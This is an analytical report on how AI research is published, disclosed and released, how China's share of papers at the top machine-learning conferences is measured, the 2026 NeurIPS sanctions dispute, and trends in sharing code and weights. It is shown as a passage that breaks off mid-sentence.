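# Open publication, closed models and China's share of AI research: what the evidence shows

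## What it means to publish, disclose and release AI research

AI laboratories make their work public in four main forms: research papers, technical reports on particular models, code and data, and the trained models themselves. Few laboratories use all four. One company can submit papers to every major conference but keep its best model on its own servers, while another can let anyone download its best model but say almost nothing about the training data. People use both "open" and "closed" to describe each of these companies.

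The ambiguity is most misleading in arguments about China. Researchers in China write a growing share of the papers at the top machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), and some Chinese companies now withhold their strongest models. Together, these facts don't establish that China accounts for a growing share of closed AI research. That may be true, but nobody can test the claim without first specifying which form of publication it concerns.

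### What an outsider can do with each form

A research paper describes a method and the experiments behind it, and a conference has other researchers review it before accepting it. Readers can then try the idea on their own models. Google's paper on the transformer, the design under nearly all current language models, circulated widely, for example. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, credits it with supercharging the development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT. OpenAI was able to build on the paper without Google's code or a Google model.

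A technical report is a developer's own account of how it built and tested a model, and it is usually not peer reviewed. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the 17 components that a complete release should contain. Under the framework, the report should help users understand the model's performance and uses, but it need not contain enough detail to reproduce the results. A system card is a similar but narrower document that covers safety tests, risks and safeguards.

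A developer who advertises "open code" may have released only the inference code, the evaluation code or the training code. Inference code runs a finished model. Evaluation code, together with the test questions, lets an outsider repeat the developer's tests and check the reported scores. Rebuilding the model also requires the training code and the training data.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, train it further and examine its internal workings, but cannot read from them what the developer trained it on. White and colleagues therefore put a release of weights, architecture and light documentation in the lowest of their three classes, where people can use and alter the model but cannot confirm everything its producer claims. The next class adds the code, which lets people test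 those claims. Only the top class, which adds the training datasets and a full research paper, allows reproduction from end to end. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot take them back or monitor their use, as it could with a hosted service.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps other parts private. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a current example. Z.ai released the weights in August 2026 after carrying out security reviews, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

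"Open-source" is, or should be, a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets out its requirements for AI in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. People must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. For that, they need the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers must release all the training data they can legally share and fully describe the rest, including where it came from and how they filtered and labelled it.

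White and colleagues use a different standard. They require the datasets themselves for their top class and are strict about licences at every level. They don't classify the language model BLOOM as open, because its licence restricts what people may do with it, although an earlier scale of openness had counted it as open. Careful researchers can therefore classify the same release differently, so any percentage of "open" models depends on the standard used.

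Few releases meet the stricter standard. According to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, most models labelled "open" are only open-weight. A current open-source example is Olmicro, a family of five small language models from Ai2, a US non-profit institute. Ai2 released the weights, training data, training code and evaluation results with *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026. It also released 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to find out when an ability first appeared, or restart training from that point. A university could also rebuild the models. Ai2 says pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine, and training the largest, with 2.7 billion parameters (individual weights, the usual measure of model size), takes about a week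 on 16 such machines.

The same openness may mean less for a very large model, since few people could afford to use what is released. Developers can still release large models this openly, however. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released the K2 Horizon family with its training data and code. The largest model in the family has 375 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

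A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Qwen4-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba launched in November 2026 as its flagship (its most capable general model), is closed. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba's Qwen series is nevertheless the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, and that Alibaba promised smaller versions of the new model soon. Alibaba also published some facts about Qwen4-Max. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, a technology blog's summary and not a strong source, reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). It adds that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card.

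OpenAI also has both closed and open-weight models. It has kept GPT-4 closed, while *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) lists its gpt-oss-120b as the highest-ranking open-weight model from a US laboratory at the time. Ai2 is unusual among developers in publishing, disclosing and releasing its work. It also presents its model work at research conferences, most recently in a session at COLM, a meeting on language models, in October 2026.

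| Developer | Papers and reports | Code and data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: long technical report, without model size or training details | GPT-4: evaluation framework public, dataset construction withheld | GPT-4 withheld; gpt-oss-120b public |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max: parameter counts, no technical report by late November 2026 | Qwen4-Max: no release reported | Qwen4-Max withheld; Qwen3 public under a permissive licence |
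| Ai2 | Olmicro: technical report; other models presented at COLM | Olmicro: training data and code public | Olmicro public, with checkpoints |

### From open conferences to the GPT-4 report

In the 2010s companies published freely, partly because they needed to attract academics. Albergotti describes how they hired researchers away from universities with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. The papers went to conferences and, often months earlier, to free online archives as preprints. Researchers shared code and datasets and compared their results on common tests. argmin's *Public Intelligence*, a 2026 essay that argues for open models, gives an example of what this made possible: in less than a year, high-quality models for ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test, went from something only Google could train to something a person could build on a desktop computer.

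OpenAI departed from the custom in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by people at OpenAI, describes how the company released the rest in stages. A version with 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, OpenAI gave four research groups access to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

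OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 tested whether a laboratory can describe a model publicly while keeping its weights back. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated the model. The Munich student decided not to publish his version, but the Brown group published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that withholding the weights could no longer provide security, since motivated people could reproduce the results anyway. They also found minimal evidence of misuse, but they had mainly watched public forums and said they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. It is hard to tell from this whether the delay prevented harm or whether there was little harm to prevent.

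Later developers copied the method with mixed success. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's weights but explained the model; with GPT-4, it withheld much of the explanation too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains exam results, benchmark scores and an extensive system card, and OpenAI released its evaluation framework as open-source software alongside it. But OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. It promised to share further details with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

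One passage shows how much a developer can display under such a policy without giving anything away. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, before training finished. It did so by fitting a curve to models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. OpenAI printed the formula without the fitted values of a, b and c, and it drew the chart on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers can see that the prediction came true, but they can't work out how much compute GPT-4 took. They must also trust OpenAI about contamination, because nobody without the training data could check for it directly. OpenAI disclosed that parts of a test suite called BIG-bench had accidentally ended up in that data, so it left the suite out of its reported results.

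OpenAI's GPT-4 report now looks fairly informative compared with the documentation for its more recent models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) finds that GPT-3 came with a full research paper, while information about the recent models is scattered across system cards, launch posts and model pages.

### Three readings of "China's share of closed AI research"

Research is closed when a laboratory announces, sells or uses its results but withholds the methods, code or weights that others would need to check or rebuild them. An open-weight model can come from closed research in this sense if its developer withholds the training code. "China's share" of such work can mean at least three quantities.

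People often take China's share of AI research to mean its share of all AI papers. Measuring that share requires a list of papers from defined conferences, the institutions of their authors, and a rule for papers with authors in several countries. These data exist, and such counts are common. But they include only public papers, so a rising Chinese share is evidence of more open publication from China. A large number of papers also does not prove that a company is open about what matters most to it. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that big technology companies still published many papers, but that the papers had become less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

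A second reading concerns papers that withhold code or weights. Here someone has to go through the papers, record the authors' countries, and check whether each one links to working code, data and weights. They should leave out papers that trained no model, which have no weights to withhold. Even with good data, the result is easy to misread. Let s be China's share of all papers, p the fraction of Chinese papers that withhold code, and q the same fraction for everyone else. China's share of the withholding papers is then

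sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

Suppose that s is 30% and that both groups withhold code half the time. China's share of the withholding papers is then 30%. Now suppose that s rises to 40% and Chinese authors become more open, so that p falls to 40% while q stays at 50%. China's share of the withholding papers rises to about 35%. China's share of closed papers can therefore grow even while Chinese researchers close less of their work. The better measure of whether they are becoming more secretive is p, the rate at which they withhold code.

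The third reading is China's share of closed flagship models. Measuring it requires a dated list of developers, with each one's flagship, its country and the status of its weights. Because the list is short, one company's decision can change the share considerably. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* reports that in 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance kept their top products closed while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai released models openly. The date matters because a model's status can change. The full GPT-2 would have counted as closed in June 2019 but as open that December.

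None of these quantities includes research that a company never mentions, and no study appears to have measured the second or third directly. The closest dataset is in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The paper compiles the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, from June 2020 to August 2025. It also records the developers' countries and uses paid annotators to collect details such as data sources for 2,875 of the most popular models. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Among models from the last year of the data, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and US developers had 15.8%.

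The first finding is not necessarily a consequence of the second. Over the same period, downloads also shifted towards unaffiliated users and towards groups that repackage other people's models, and either shift could have lowered disclosure. A researcher could come close to answering the second reading by splitting the disclosure figures by country, but the result would cover models weighted by popularity, not papers. The dataset can't be used to answer the third reading, because a model gets onto Hugging Face only when someone uploads its weights, which excludes closed models such as Qwen4-Max and GPT-4.

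## How large China's share of conference papers is

Reported figures for mainland China's share of papers at ICLR 2026 range from 28% to 44%, although the lowest and highest figures come from the same dataset. Much of the difference comes from how they count a paper whose authors work in different places.

### Counting one paper

A hypothetical paper has four authors: two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one at Stanford and one at Google. One of the Tsinghua authors is listed first, which in machine learning usually means she did most of the work.

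Under whole counting, every institution on a paper gets one full credit, however many of its people took part. A paper from Tsinghua, Stanford and Google therefore produces three credits. Adding these up by country gives China one and the United States two, whereas giving each country one credit per paper counts them equally.

Fractional counting divides a single credit for each paper, usually in proportion to the number of authors. If half of a paper's authors are at Tsinghua and a quarter each are at Stanford and Google, China and the United States each get half the credit. Dividing the credit equally among the three institutions instead gives the United States two-thirds.

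First-author counting credits the whole paper to the country where the first author works. If a paper's first author works in China and a coauthor works at Stanford, it counts as one paper for China and none for the United States. If the Stanford author were listed first, the United States would get all the credit.

| Method | Tsinghua | Stanford | Google | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
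| Whole, adding up institutions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole, one credit per country | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fractional, by institution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| First author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The American share of this one paper ranges from zero to two-thirds. Only some of these differences cancel out over thousands of papers. For example, if papers from one country tend to list more institutions, adding up whole credits will raise that country's share at every conference.

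Fractional counting by author is the best method for measuring a country's share of total output. For a conference with N papers, the share of country c is

share(c) = (1/N) × Σ a_i(c) / a_i

where a_i is the number of authors on paper i, a_i(c) is the number of them who work in country c, and the sum runs over all the papers. The method requires an affiliation for every author. First-author counting requires only one per paper, and it answers a different question: who led the work.

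### NeurIPS 2025

The main track of NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Position papers and papers on datasets and benchmarks went through separate tracks, so a count that includes them has a larger total.

Other totals are less official. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, which draws on the reviewing platform OpenReview, lists 5,275 accepted papers, 15 fewer than the organisers report. It lists only 5,526 submissions, apparently because it has records for just 251 rejected papers. Calculating the acceptance rate from these figures would give a misleadingly high 95%.

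The clearest count by country comes from The Economist, which found 2,152 papers with a first author working in China and 1,810 with one working in the United States. It puts the shares at around 37% and 32%, and says 2025 was the first year China led both America and Europe. The country figures add up to 5,763 papers, 473 more than the main track accepted, so the count probably includes other tracks.

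Paper Copilot's own page gives much larger numbers, 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States. These appear to count every author on every paper. They can't be counts of papers, because each is well above the number that NeurIPS accepted. China leads the United States by 33% on this measure but by only 19% among first authors, as one would expect if papers led from China have longer author lists.

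The two counts are not independent, either. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reproduces the first-author chart and credits the data to The Economist, NeurIPS and Paper Copilot. Both counts also seem to include Hong Kong in China. Paper Copilot ranks Australia eighth among countries, with 455 author entries, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong alone has 439. Hong Kong has several other research universities, so it would almost certainly be on the list if the site counted it separately.

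Two counts put Tsinghua first but differ on which institution comes second. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), produced for AI World, a project affiliated with a European think tank, analyses all accepted papers. It counts each distinct affiliation once per paper, including both affiliations of an author who holds a university post and a company job. KrASIA reports that this count placed Google second and Peking University third. Paper Copilot counts author entries instead, with 859 for Tsinghua, 607 for Peking University and 550 for Google. Counting by paper could put Google ahead of Peking University if Google's authors are spread over more papers, with fewer on each.

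Claims that Google leads may come from older counts. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* lists 580 author entries for Google and 363 for Tsinghua. The United States also led China at that conference, by 4,639 to 3,106. The change by NeurIPS 2025 is large, though part of it may be due to differences between the two conferences.

Another weakness of some of these counts is that they take affiliations from OpenReview profiles, which show where an author works now, not necessarily where she did the research. *ICLR 2026 Affiliation Dataset*, a description of Dmytro Lopushanskyy's ICLR data posted by stared, gives the example of a paper written at the University of British Columbia that a profile-based count would assign to Wyoming. A Tsinghua student who joins Google after submitting a paper would count for Google, and an American student who takes a job at ByteDance would count for China.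 Nobody seems to have measured which of these errors is more common.

### ICLR and ICML 2026

The 44% figure comes from a chart that went viral after ICLR met in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, made it from the affiliations printed on 5,356 accepted papers. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* explains that the chart uses whole counting, which gives each institution on a paper a full credit, and that its percentages are shares of the credits that went to the top 50 institutions. Mainland Chinese institutions had about 44% of those credits, and US institutions had about 32%.

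The chart leaves out every institution below the top 50 and counts a joint paper by Tsinghua and Alibaba twice, so its percentages are not shares of all papers, though many people read them that way. cnyes' *AI研究格局巨變*, a report from a Taiwanese financial news site, gives mainland China 43.7% of the papers, adds 7.7% for Hong Kong, and concludes that China controls more than half of the conference's output, which the data don't support.

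BestHub's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers* makes a similar mistake when it credits China with 5,000 papers, which would leave about 350 for all other countries. It also credits the United States with 222 oral papers, which are presented as talks. That is more than the conference's total, since only about 4% of papers, or roughly 214, are orals. These figures make sense only as counts of institutional credits.

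The fractional count in Lopushanskyy's dataset gives mainland China 28.1% and the United States 28.3%. Mainland China's share is lower than the 44% in the chart because the fractional count splits credit for joint papers and includes smaller institutions. Including smaller institutions probably matters, since the share of everyone outside the two countries rises from about 24% in the chart to about 44% in the fractional count, and splitting credit seems unlikely to explain that rise alone. Counting only first authors reduces Tsinghua's total from 332 papers to 174, which is still more than any other institution's.

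AI World's own count for ICLR, *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), gives Chinese institutions about 40% of the author affiliations on posters, the ordinary accepted papers. That is the largest share but not a majority, despite the title. This time AI World also took affiliations from the papers themselves, so the difference between these results and its NeurIPS 2025 results should not be read as a trend.

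| Count | What it divides | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, The Economist | First authors of 5,763 papers | 37% | 32% |
| ICLR 2026, South China Morning Post | Whole credits of the top 50 institutions | 44% (mainland) | 32% |
| ICLR 2026, South China Morning Post | Fractional credits, full dataset | 28.1% (mainland) | 28.3% |
| ICLR 2026, AI World | Author affiliations on posters | about 40% | about 30% |

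For ICML 2026 there are only totals, with no comparable split by country. The conference received 24,661 submissions and accepted 6,552, according to its fact sheet (ICML, 2026). In 2025 it received 12,107 and accepted 3,260, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. Because the conference roughly doubled in size, a country can have published many more papers there in 2026 and still have lost share.

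The evidence that China's share is rising is stronger than the evidence for any exact level. The Economist's first-author series runs from 2016 to 2025. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) compared all accepted papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest contributor and was growing faster than any other region. A fair estimate of China's share is between three and four papers in ten. Whether China is ahead of the United States or level with it depends on the method.

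### Universities, companies and why the share is rising

Most of China's papers come from universities and public research institutes. Of the eight affiliations with the most author entries at NeurIPS 2025, six are mainland Chinese universities or academies, one is the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and the only company is Google. At ICLR 2026, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent had 447 papers between them, according to cnyes. BestHub's figures for the five leading Chinese academic institutions add up to 1,228. Both totals count some joint papers more than once, and other Chinese companies also publish, but the difference is too large for these factors to reverse.

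The South China Morning Post describes Chinese and American technology companies as neck and neck in the ICLR ranking. China's lead in whole counting therefore owes a lot to its universities, which mostly don't sell access to a flagship model and have little commercial reason to hide a method. But universities and companies overlap, since many leading authors hold a university post and also work at a large AI laboratory.

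Several things besides better research could be raising China's share. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, that China's open-source culture may encourage them to publish, and that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. China's share of open papers can therefore rise when American companies publish less. If US laboratories had presented 300 fewer papers at NeurIPS 2025 and the number of Chinese papers had stayed the same, China's first-author share would have been 39% instead of 37%.

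Another cause is that more Chinese graduates stay in China. The Economist took a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers and traced the education of their almost 4,000 authors, using the method that MacroPolo, a think tank, had applied to the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The share of authors with a Chinese undergraduate degree who had remained in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025.

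Counts by affiliation and by origin give quite different results. Half of the NeurIPS 2025 authors began their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, and about 35% of the authors at American institutions have a Chinese undergraduate degree. Papers by the latter group count as American in every table above, which is correct for measuring which institutions publish. One social-media user quoted by the South China Morning Post, partly joking, called the whole field "basically a Chinese racket", but he mixed the two measures by adding Chinese-American researchers in the United States to institutions in China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

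Most Chinese researchers who moved to America have stayed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at US organisations and had papers at NeurIPS 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the people who never come a more worrying sign for America, though it warns that the data on them are limited.

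The Economist projects that, if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those in America two to one by 2028. In its own first-author figures, the ratio was about 1.2 to one in 2025. It would have to rise very quickly to reach two to one within three years, and the projection also depends on the incentives to publish at NeurIPS staying the same.

### Volume and influence

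Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey that covers AI publications generally and not only the top machine-learning venues, finds that China leads in both the number of publications and total citations. The number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. These citation figures suggest that China's large share of papers does not consist mostly of minor work.

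A country that publishes more will collect more total citations even if its average paper is ordinary, so the top-100 figure is more informative. It shows China's growth extending to the most influential work. But the rise is only eight papers, and a list of 100 can shift by a few papers for reasons that have little to do with national strength. MUFG says that US patents and publications receive significantly more global citations than Chinese ones. That could be consistent with China's figures if American work has more citations per paper or more readers abroad.

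Reviewers' choices are less favourable to China. At ICLR 2026, Chinese institutions had about 40% of affiliations on posters but only 30% on oral papers, while US institutions had about 30% on posters and 40% on oral papers. The papers come from the same year and review process, so this comparison is a good test of selection at the top. But it measures what reviewers and organisers thought of papers before publication, while citations measure how other researchers later used them.

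Best-paper awards are too few to show how large China's share is. A researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025, and researchers from Princeton and the University of Washington led the others. At ICLR 2026, two of the three recognised papers came from US institutions and the third from Europe. A Tsinghua team won a best-paper award at ICML 2026, according to Leiphone's *ICML 2026 开幕，清华团队获最佳论文奖，DeepMind 经典巨作拿下时间检验奖*.

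China leads in publications, but the AI Index counts fewer notable AI models from China in 2025 (35) than from the United States (59).

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026 NeurIPS came close to excluding some of the institutions behind these numbers. On 23 March it added a clause to its 2026 handbook saying that US law required it to reject submissions from sanctioned institutions, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on a personal blog. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covers many kinds of restrictions. Various US agencies have sanctioned Huawei, the drone maker DJI, the chipmaker SMIC, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, among others, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

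The lists have different legal effects. For many of the organisations the tool covers, the United States limits business dealings but has no rule about academic publishing, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. NeurIPS at first defended the clause by citing legal requirements on the foundation that runs the conference.

The China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computer scientists, responded quickly. On 25 March it asked researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and to send it no papers, and threatened to remove the conference from its catalogue of recommended venues unless NeurIPS corrected the rule. The Chinese Association of Automation said a day later that it would delete NeurIPS from its own list, as HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* (2026) reports. Such lists can matter a great deal to academics who need top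 conference papers to win promotion. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) also reports resignations by senior researchers.

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, joined in. It announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026, redirect the money to other conferences, and no longer recognise papers from the meeting in its own programmes.

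NeurIPS corrected the rule the same day. NeurIPS (2026) apologises and says that, because of a miscommunication with its lawyers, it had linked to a tool that covered much more than it was legally required to. The corrected rule applies only to the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, which the government uses mainly for terrorist groups and criminal organisations. NeurIPS says this was also its policy in previous years.

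The China Association for Science and Technology then softened its position. UDN's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* reports that the association still refused to pay for attendance, but said that researchers were free to submit and could use other funds. It would continue to recognise NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier. Researchers with 2026 papers could apply for recognition, and the national society for their field would assess the work. The association left its policy for 2027 open.

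It is unknown whether any of this reduced Chinese submissions. The October 2026 newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) gives neither a submission total nor a breakdown by country. NeurIPS still lists people from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, among its 2026 organisers, which is weak evidence that the break was not complete.

The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI, a general AI conference outside the top three machine-learning venues, in its catalogue. The downgrade did not reduce submissions from Chinese researchers, who sent more papers to IJCAI 2026 than anyone else, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems kept many of them from attending. A lower rating is a milder measure than a boycott, but the case suggests that official disapproval alone may not stop authors from submitting to a well-known conference.

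Once the list of accepted NeurIPS 2026 papers is available, an analyst could run a better test by comparing the change in China's first-author share at NeurIPS with the change at ICML over the same year, using affiliations from the papers themselves. A fall at NeurIPS alone would suggest that the dispute had an effect. It would not show that Chinese research had become more closed, because researchers could have published the same papers at another conference.

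## How often conference papers share code, data and model weights

The share of AI conference papers with public code rose steeply between 2014 and 2024 and now seems to be levelling off. It is about half under a strict definition of public code and about two-thirds under a looser one. Far fewer papers come with model weights. There appear to be no published figures on whether Chinese authors withhold code more or less often than others.

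### What changed between 2014 and 2024

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the text of each paper for seven items: public code, at least one open dataset, the division of the data into training and test sets, pseudocode (a step-by-step outline of the algorithm), and descriptions of the hardware, the software versions and the experimental setup. They excluded purely theoretical papers, which left 52,328.

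The share of papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share using open datasets rose from 68% to 91%. The share with both rose from 11% to 64%, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) found that the percentage of papers with code at machine-learning, robotics and control conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021.

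The definition of open code is fairly generous. A paper qualified if its authors linked to a repository, clearly stated that they were releasing the code, or included it in the supplementary material. Promises to release code later or on request did not count. Nobody followed the links, so the 69% includes any papers whose repositories have disappeared or were always empty.

Coakley and colleagues developed their questions on 400 papers that people had already annotated, then checked the results by hand on another 160 chosen at random. For open code, precision was 88.9% and recall 97.3%. These figures imply that the language model classified 81 of the 160 papers as sharing code, while people found only 74. If it overcounted by the same proportion in 2024, the true figure for that year would be about 63%, so an error of this size can't explain a fivefold rise.

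### Estimating how many papers someone could reproduce

Coakley and colleagues also estimate how often an independent team could repeat the experiments and reach the same conclusions. They did not rerun anything themselves. They took two success rates from an earlier study, 86% for papers with open code and data and 33% for papers with open data only, and applied them to each year's papers:

estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with both) + 0.33 × (share with open data only)

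In 2024, 64% of papers had both open code and open data, and 27% had open data without code. Weighting these shares by 0.86 and 0.33 gives 55% + 9%, or 64%, which matches the share of papers with both only by coincidence. The same calculation for 2014 gives 28%.

The remaining 9% of papers in 2024 used only private data. The formula in effect counts them all as failures. Leaving them out of the total would raise the estimate to about 70%.

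The two success rates come from Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They chose 30 highly cited papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and discarded eight that required data or hardware they couldn't realistically get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data, and five of the 15 with data alone. One paper counted as partly reproduced even though the team had completed only one of its ten experiments.

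These rates are very uncertain because they come from only seven papers with both code and data and 15 with data alone. By the method Coakley and colleagues use, the 95% confidence intervals are about 49% to 97% for the first group and about 15% to 58% for the second. For 2024, the formula gives 35% with the two lower limits and 78% with the two upper limits.

The 33% may also be due as much to the time limit as to the papers. Gundersen and colleagues list lack of time as a cause for seven of the ten data-only papers they failed to reproduce. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. Using his rate for the data-only papers raises the 2024 estimate to about 72%, although he defined success differently.

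Other considerations point to a lower figure. The formula assumes the success rates stayed the same for 11 years and at all five conferences, but an experiment that needs hundreds of processors is hard to repeat even with the code, and Gundersen and colleagues excluded such papers from their rates. Authors who share code may also be more careful, in which case making everyone else share it would help less than the difference between 33% and 86% suggests.

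Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain and note that their yes-or-no answers don't distinguish a fragment of code from a complete, well-documented repository. The increase since 2014 is more believable than the 64% figure, because the estimate more than doubles using the lower limits and rises by over 30 points using the upper limits.

### What the repositories contain

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, applied a stricter test to papers from the three top machine-learning conferences and two computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, from 2021 to 2025. They used a small language model to pick out the link most likely to lead to each paper's code. They then tried to download the repository and used the model to check it for training code, test code and weights.

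At ICLR in 2024, for example, the model found a likely code link in 85% of accepted papers. The repository downloaded successfully for 64% of papers, and it contained training or test code for 52% but model weights for only 22%.

The percentages below divide the counts in the study's appendix by the number of accepted papers. "Code" means training code, test code or both.

| Conference | Code 2021 | Code 2022 | Code 2023 | Code 2024 | Code 2025 | Weights 2024 | Weights 2025 |
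|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 38.4% | 38.2% | 46.3% | 50.9% | 49.3% | 21.0% | 16.7% |
| ICML | 31.3% | 40.1% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.5% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| ICLR | 47.7% | 52.2% | 52.0% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| CVPR | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 46.2% | 44.1% | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| ICCV | 42.1% | – | 47.9% | – | 41.0% | – | 25.4% |

Counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues show a clear fall in code sharing in 2025 only at the computer-vision conferences. The fall was largest at ICCV, which meets every other year, where the proportion of papers sharing code dropped seven percentage points from 2023. At ICML the proportion rose slightly in 2025. At ICLR it has hardly changed since 2022, and the small drop in 2025 disappears if only the papers the researchers managed to download are counted in the total. These counts don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that code sharing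 declined markedly at all five conferences in 2025, and that the decline began in 2023 at CVPR and ICLR.

The NeurIPS figure for 2025 is doubtful. The share of papers with training code fell from 47% to 36%, and the share with test code from 47% to 39%, yet the share with at least one of them fell by less than two points. This is possible only if the two overlapped far less than in any other year, so one of the counts may be wrong. The language model also found a supposed code link in 96% of the 2025 papers, up from 73% in 2023, but 41% of those links failed to download, and some were probably not code links at all. If the model picks the wrong link, it can miss a real repository, because the procedure assumes that each paper has at most one.

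Late releases could account for part of any decline in 2025. Some authors put up an empty repository and fill it months later. The researchers were collecting citation counts in January 2026, weeks after NeurIPS 2025, and if they downloaded the repositories at about the same time, they will have missed anything added later. Broken links have the opposite effect on the trend, because they accumulate with age and make earlier years look less open than they were.

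Hicsonmez and colleagues asked the language model whether each repository involved training, but their published totals don't separate the papers that trained no model and so had no weights to withhold. Across the three machine-learning conferences in 2025, 18% of papers came with weights. That figure therefore measures what other researchers can use, but it is weak evidence of how often researchers withhold weights.

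Public code doesn't always work, either. *ReproRepo* (2026) collects 7,553 reproducibility problems that users reported on the repositories of 1,149 papers. Those papers make up about 9% of a pool of 12,686 from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. The true proportion with problems is probably higher, since many of the reports concern a few popular repositories, and faults in code that nobody has tried go unreported.

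### How far the two studies conflict

The headline of one study is a sixfold improvement and the headline of the other is a decline, but Coakley and colleagues stop in 2024 and cannot say anything about 2025. In the years that both studies cover, they agree closely on how fast code sharing grew at the three top machine-learning conferences:

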